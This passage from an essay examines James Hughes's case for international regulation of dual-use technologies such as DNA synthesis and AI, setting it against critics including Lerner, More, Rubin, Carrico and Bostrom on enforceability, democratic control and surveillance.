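Companies have also been more willing to accept regulation than Hughes expected. Cost is a major barrier to wider screening, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, so firms that screen carefully are at a disadvantage and have a reason to want a law that binds their competitors. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress.

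### AI and the "facility"

Hughes wrote that in AI research "the idea of a 'facility' is completely irrelevant", so surveillance would have to extend throughout the world's computer networks. He turned out to be wrong about training the most advanced models, which requires data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. These are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the advanced chips inside them. Inspectors could visit the sites, and governments could keep a register of chips much like Church's register of synthesisers.

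Hughes was closer to the truth about what happens after training. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can download the model and modify it with far less computing power than training it took. A thief who stole a private model's weights could spread them the same way. No authority can recall every copy. Inspection would therefore do the most good before a model is released, because controlling it afterwards could require the network-wide surveillance Hughes described.

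The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the regime Hughes proposed than any AI rules that existed when he wrote. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so the threat of losing access to a large market partly serves the purpose Hughes intended for sanctions.

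Hughes wanted inspectors in military and private laboratories, but the EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. EU members had also been handing powers to common institutions for decades, so their agreement is weak evidence that the United States and China would accept a shared inspector.

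### Whether states would consent

Hughes rejected relinquishment because states would not agree to it, but his own plan also needs those states to agree. He admitted that in 2006, calls for powerful transnational agencies might sound "as quixotic as" calls to abolish the technologies.

Regulation removes one obstacle, because it lets governments and firms keep most of the benefits of dual-use technologies. But they would still dislike inspection. In 2001, for example, the United States accepted the ban on biological weapons but objected to inspectors. Hughes thought the more invasive monitoring that GNR technologies require would increase this resistance.

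Joy's verification would have met much the same resistance, as Joy predicted. Hughes added the agencies, registers and penalties that Joy had left out. His inspectors would have a harder job in one respect, because they would have to work out whether a permitted machine had a forbidden purpose, whereas under a complete ban any replicating machine would be a violation. But a laboratory that can work legally has a reason to register and cooperate, while a ban might drive the same work underground, as Kurzweil had warned.

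Hughes answered the charge that his proposal was impractical by citing Albert Einstein. In a 1947 open letter to the United Nations, Einstein had argued that countries would never fully agree on the control of atomic energy until they modified the traditional idea of national sovereignty. Einstein called for a supranational authority with enough power to keep the peace. Hughes said repeating this call was not utopian, because political change often surprises experts. Few had expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did. He thought a global popular movement could force reluctant states and corporations to put survival first, and concluded that "we really have no other choice".

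Einstein's campaign is a discouraging precedent. He wanted voters worldwide to elect the United Nations General Assembly directly, and he wanted the Security Council to answer to the Assembly. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) records that the United Nations adopted none of his proposals. Four Soviet scientists attacked the idea of world government as a front for American imperialism. Hughes acknowledged that creating such institutions would be as hard as it had been since 1947.

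The rest of Hughes's answer would support relinquishment equally well. A movement strong enough to impose inspectors on the great powers could probably also ban some dangerous designs, and unexpected political change could make either possible. Joy, too, had called his remedy, relinquishment, the only realistic alternative, but the need for a policy does not show that governments will adopt it.

The proposal also has a timing problem. Hughes said that people should handle these threats as they had handled toxic chemicals and dangerous cars, by investigating them, educating the public and pressing for new laws. But such laws have usually followed visible deaths and injuries, and he wanted a movement to win much more intrusive rules before a disaster that might persuade people to support them.

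A better defence of regulation is that countries can introduce it in stages. A government that screens DNA orders on its own gives up very little, while one that abandons biotechnology on its own loses medicines and industries. The American policy and the AI Act both began without a worldwide treaty. They make some misuse harder, but neither can stop a determined government or a well-equipped group working outside its reach. Hughes proposed global enforcement because of such cases.

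### Lerner's case against global governance

Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, doubts that such a regime is achievable and thinks it could make people less safe. He is criticizing global governance as a general answer to existential threats. He argues that states will judge the risks of AI and nanotechnology differently because some have much more to gain from them. He also argues that voluntary codes would be easy to evade, and that experiments in these fields could be cheap and small enough to escape notice. This last claim repeats Hughes's mistake about AI facilities, at least for training the most advanced models.

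Lerner's more original argument is that a single institution tends towards groupthink. Its analysts may settle on the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, and people who disagree may keep quiet to protect their careers. He prefers several independent efforts. If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, he calculates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

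This is a good reason to have many laboratories working on vaccines, since everyone can benefit if any of them succeeds. But the same arithmetic counts against Lerner when one failure can harm everyone. If ten countries regulate independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of letting a dangerous replicator escape, the chance of at least one escape is also about 65 per cent. Common rules could raise standards in the countries most likely to fail, though they would not remove the risk.

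Lerner also argues that national governments act more decisively because they have clear political accountability. He cites the Manhattan Project, NASA's search for asteroids and the race to the Moon. One country could achieve each of these goals largely on its own, but controlling a replicator requires restraint from everyone able to build one. The Manhattan Project also created the danger that Einstein wanted a world authority to control.

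Hughes's proposal for AI is surprisingly mild. He suggests that scientists adopt voluntary guidelines like those agreed at Asilomar in 1975, partly to ward off stricter government rules. Yet earlier in the same article he doubted that scientists would give up pioneering experiments when no government prohibited them and the rewards were enormous.

Hughes could accept much of the argument about independent research. He wanted both national and international funds for protective technologies. Countries could run competing vaccine programmes while enforcing a common rule against synthesising smallpox.

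## Democratic control, surveillance and the charge of authoritarianism

An agency that could search laboratories, cut passages from scientific papers and call for military force would be dangerous if nobody controlled it. Hughes expected democratic politics to control it. He had set out his politics before the 2007 chapter, mainly while arguing with other transhumanists about how much government their future would need.

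### Between bans and the market

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes wrote that people already disagreed about economics and culture, and would increasingly disagree about whether humans should take control of their own biology. He put transhumanists at one end of this new political division and "bio-Luddites", drawn from both the religious right and the anti-corporate left, at the other. He wrote that most transhumanists had been libertarians until very recently, so defenders of the technologies had paid little attention to equality.

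Hughes gave the libertarians several reasons to accept a strong state, the first being the risk of catastrophe. Like Joy, he thought private liability could not cover the destruction of the biosphere, so governments would have to take the precautions. Hughes welcomed this conclusion, which had made Joy uncomfortable.

Hughes also had a political reason for preferring regulation. If voters fear a technology and can choose only between a free market and a ban, many will choose the ban. He argued that effective safety rules would reassure them. He also wanted national health insurance to cover genetic choice and enhancement, because otherwise wealthy parents could buy their children better health, higher intelligence and longer lives while others went without.

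In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes (2004) developed these ideas into a fuller programme. He asks which technologies should be mandatory, voluntary or forbidden, and looks to democratic institutions to decide, so a particular technology could still be banned. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review in Reason, quotes the book's plans for a United Nations that could tax companies and countries, keep a "permanent standing international army" and regulate the health and environmental risks of new technologies. Hughes had therefore adopted global regulation backed by force, the main idea of the 2007 chapter, at least three years earlier.

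The book also warns, in a passage quoted in Glenn's (2005) *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, that self-aware machines may lack empathy and morality, so society would have to balance its duty to recognise them against protecting its existing citizens. Glenn thought Hughes had more in common with moderately cautious critics of technology than his attacks on them suggested. Her remark also fits the 2007 chapter, in which he called Joy's essay a "Luddite jeremiad" and then endorsed its account of the danger.

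Universal access is harder to reconcile with safety when the technology can replicate, because each additional user might misuse it. Under Hughes's own plan, only approved laboratories could buy DNA synthesisers. He could, without contradiction, offer everyone the treatments while restricting the tools that make them, but the tools would be hard to restrict if they were cheap.

The political scientist Charles Rubin was much less sympathetic. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, Rubin (2006) accused Hughes and other advocates of enhancement of reducing every problem to safety and distribution. He asked whether some powers with good uses might be so destructive that a wise society would choose not to develop them. He also complained that *Citizen Cyborg* never systematically considered what a bad person might do with the technologies. The 2007 chapter partly meets this complaint, since it discusses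 terrorists and secret state programmes, but Hughes did not address Rubin's question of whether some particular capability would be better left undeveloped despite its benefits.

In a 2005 lecture, Hughes put the choice more starkly. He said that either people can build institutions that manage technological risks, or they will always suffer for trying to control their own condition and must keep society and technology as they are. This leaves out the most likely case, in which institutions manage some risks well and others badly. Governments could then regulate the technologies whose risks institutions manage well and prohibit the rest.

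Reason's reviewer also objected that democratic majorities may not want what Hughes wants. Germany, Austria and Norway had banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, and elected American legislators had once authorised the sterilisation of tens of thousands of people. The reviewer wanted to keep decisions about enhancement private. That would protect someone who wants to alter his own body, but it would not protect other people from a plague that spreads. Hughes has to rely on public decisions for such dangers, and a majority might choose relinquishment. He could call that choice unwise or impractical, but it would be as democratic as his own proposal.

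### Open societies and secret research

In the 2007 chapter, Hughes acknowledged that monitoring research and restricting publication raise "grave questions about the balance of safety with freedom". He answered that freedom also contributes to safety. He thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed regimes, and that regulators in a free and transparent society were more likely to notice danger.

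Much of the monitoring would fall to people outside government, such as trade unions and campaign groups, who can watch what laboratories do and raise the alarm. People living under authoritarian governments can't organise in response to an environmental poison or a suspicious pattern of disease. Democracies can also tolerate fairly independent advisers, and Hughes gave the example of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress. He conceded that citizens' groups and regulators are often weaker than corporations and the military, but they can at least investigate and publicise what they find.

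A Soviet accident supports Hughes's argument. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate on site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A free press and independent doctors would have made the official story much harder to maintain. Hughes does not discuss the case, but he lists a book on the outbreak among his references.

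But democracies also keep military secrets, and Hughes's own chapter contains some of the best examples. Under the strategic arms treaties of the early 1990s, the United States would not accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of its nuclear facilities. It also opposed inspections for biological weapons, partly to protect secret biodefence work. A September 2001 New York Times article, which is in Hughes's reference list, reported that the country had been carrying out secret germ research that some officials said tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

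Journalists could publish this, which counts in favour of an open society. But the research had already gone on for several years, and the report came about six weeks after the American government rejected the inspection protocol, too late to influence the decision. Official advice was not secure either, since Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

So openness probably makes discovery more likely, but discovery may still come late. Openness also helps least in closed countries, where Hughes thought much of the danger lay. International inspectors would have to do the work there that unions and reporters do elsewhere, and a closed government has strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

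The argument doesn't favour regulation over relinquishment, because anyone enforcing a ban would also benefit from free unions and a free press. Joy had asked scientists to report violations even at great personal risk. That risk would be smaller in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

### Who called relinquishment authoritarian

The charge that relinquishment is authoritarian comes from Max More's essay for Extropy Institute. More predicted authoritarian control, placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats", and said Joy should have named the methods such people had used, including book burning and state control of science. He added that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

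Hughes did not make the charge of authoritarianism in the 2007 chapter. He called relinquishment quixotic, impossible and unattractive, and he objected to it because of doubts about whether it would work and concern about what would be lost. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* does not mention Joy, and the reviews of *Citizen Cyborg* by Reason, Glenn and Rubin report no such charge in the book. Unless the missing essay of about 2001 contains it, only More made the charge. It would also have been awkward for Hughes to make, because More's list of repressive methods included forbidding people to read dangerous ideas, and Hughes wanted official reviewers to remove dangerous passages before publication.

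More was right to worry about enforcement, since Joy had proposed enormous powers without saying how to limit them. But an enforced prohibition need not be authoritarian. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants in democracies, and those countries have remained free. Whether enforcement becomes authoritarian depends on how far the enforcers can intrude on ordinary life and whether the people they watch can challenge or remove them.

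More seems to have softened his own position on government. According to Hughes, thinking about catastrophes had led More and other prominent transhumanists away from libertarianism and toward supporting preventive public policies.

### The same charge against regulation

Hughes's regime does badly on the second of these tests. The chapter proposes no elected world assembly, no right of appeal for scientists whose work the reviewers censor, and no independent body to supervise the intelligence agencies. Hughes relies on continued popular pressure to keep the regulators from being weakened or captured by the interests they regulate. Voters in democracies could exert some pressure through their governments, but many members of the United Nations are not democracies, and their citizens would have no say in how an international agency used force.

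Restricting publication also weakens the safeguard Hughes valued most. If reviewers remove a passage describing a danger, a union or campaign group can't assess that danger, or tell whether the passage contained a recipe for a pathogen or evidence of an embarrassing accident. Some secrecy is unavoidable if the recipe is real. Judges or legislators could check the reviewers' decisions in private, and the reviewers could publish how many papers they altered and why, in general terms, but Hughes suggested neither.

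Having intelligence agencies scan scientific publications would also put individual researchers under suspicion. Dangerous researchers are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose analysts screened a million scientists, ten of whom were planning an attack, with a method that classified 99 per cent of each group correctly. They would probably catch all ten, but they would also flag about 10,000 innocent scientists. That might be tolerable if those flagged only had to answer a few questions, but it would be much harder to defend if they lost their jobs or laboratories.

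Hughes cared about civil liberties in other settings. In his 2002 essay he attacked American drug policy, warned that surveillance was growing more powerful and objected to vaccines against drug use that employers might impose on their workers. Yet Rubin reports that in *Citizen Cyborg* Hughes expected criminals to be the first candidates for implants that control the brain, and promised only to balance liberty carefully against the public good. That was a prediction, and an implant differs from a laboratory inspection, but the promise has the same weakness as his treatment of surveillance, because he recognised the trade-off without saying what a government must never do.

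Most of the monitoring Hughes proposes would fall on laboratories, equipment and outbreaks of disease. Few people would say that a register of DNA synthesisers made their country a dictatorship. The charge of authoritarianism becomes more serious as the equipment needed to make a pathogen gets smaller and cheaper, because inspectors would have to monitor private homes if people could make a plague there.

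### Bostrom and surveillance of everyone

Bostrom took this reasoning much further in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". As Ćirković summarises it, continued technological development under conditions like today's will make the devastation of civilisation likely. The three conditions Bostrom had in mind are that governments have limited ability to stop people from secretly doing what almost everyone condemns, that countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and that human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

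Bostrom imagined what it might take to prevent attacks with a weapon that almost anyone could make. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers when it detected something suspicious. He did not recommend building this system now, and he warned that it could help a despotic government stay in power. But if such a weapon existed, ordinary policing would probably fail, and a democracy would have to choose between extreme surveillance and an extreme risk.

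This gives relinquishment a defence based on liberty. While only a few advanced laboratories can work towards a dangerous capability, a government can enforce a ban by watching those laboratories. Once the capability is cheap and widespread, controlling it may mean watching everyone. An early, narrow ban could therefore need much less surveillance than later regulation, the opposite of what More predicted. The defence works only if the leading laboratories comply and nobody else develops the capability soon afterwards.

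### Reducing the wish to attack

The rhetorician Dale Carrico wanted to rely less on policing. In *Technology and Terror* (2006), first published as a column in 2004, he rejected both Joy's relinquishment and what he called "resignation", by which he meant leaving dangerous technology to the market. He thought both would hand development to the least scrupulous people. He proposed public regulation instead, which is close to Hughes's position, although he does not mention Hughes.

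Carrico handled the claim that bans are unenforceable more carefully than Hughes did. He broadly accepted it but pointed out that laws against murder don't prevent every murder, and nobody proposes to repeal them. He argued that if relinquishment were humanity's only hope, people would have to attempt it, however difficult. His main objection was that relinquishment would deny people better medicine, cheap goods and renewable energy.

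He took his ideas about surveillance from two short essays from 2004. The philosopher Richard Rorty wanted Western governments to publish the facts about their weapons of mass destruction and their plans for responding to an attack, so that leaders would find it harder to use a crisis as an excuse to do whatever they liked. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that if governments can't control the supply of very destructive devices, they should reduce people's reasons to use them. Carrico concluded that fighting poverty and injustice had become a matter of self-defence.

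Rorty's suggestion would fill a gap in Hughes's plan by setting limits on emergency powers before anyone was frightened. Lessig's is harder to assess. Suppose a million people could each release a deadly pathogen, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year would be about 63 per cent. Halving everyone's willingness would lower it to about 39 per cent, and a tenfold reduction to just under 10 per cent. Halving the number of people equipped to do it would help as much as halving their willingness, so social reform and licensing can support each other. Neither makes the risk acceptable on these numbers, and Carrico admitted that a few fanatics could still do irreparable harm. Ćirković later proposed reducing the number of fanatics through programmes to draw people away from totalitarian movements.

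### Hughes's movement

After the 2007 chapter, Hughes turned to how people misjudge these dangers. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) reprints the abstract of an essay in which he compared hopes and fears about technology with religious beliefs about the end of the world. He warned that both can lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to respond with fatalism. This fits his preference for regulation, since people who think disaster or salvation is inevitable have little reason to campaign for it.

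By then Carrico had become hostile to transhumanism and doubted that Hughes's version had many supporters. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), he objected that Hughes had presented a guaranteed basic income as a transhumanist cause. Carrico said that only a tiny minority of transhumanists wanted it and that more would attack it as socialism. Hughes had already admitted that libertarians had long dominated the movement.

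Hughes hoped to find allies among campaigners for reproductive rights, gay and transgender rights, and drug reform. They had good reasons to support people's right to control their own bodies, but it is less clear why they would campaign for international inspectors to have access to military laboratories. Hughes needed a movement strong enough to force governments to admit those inspectors.
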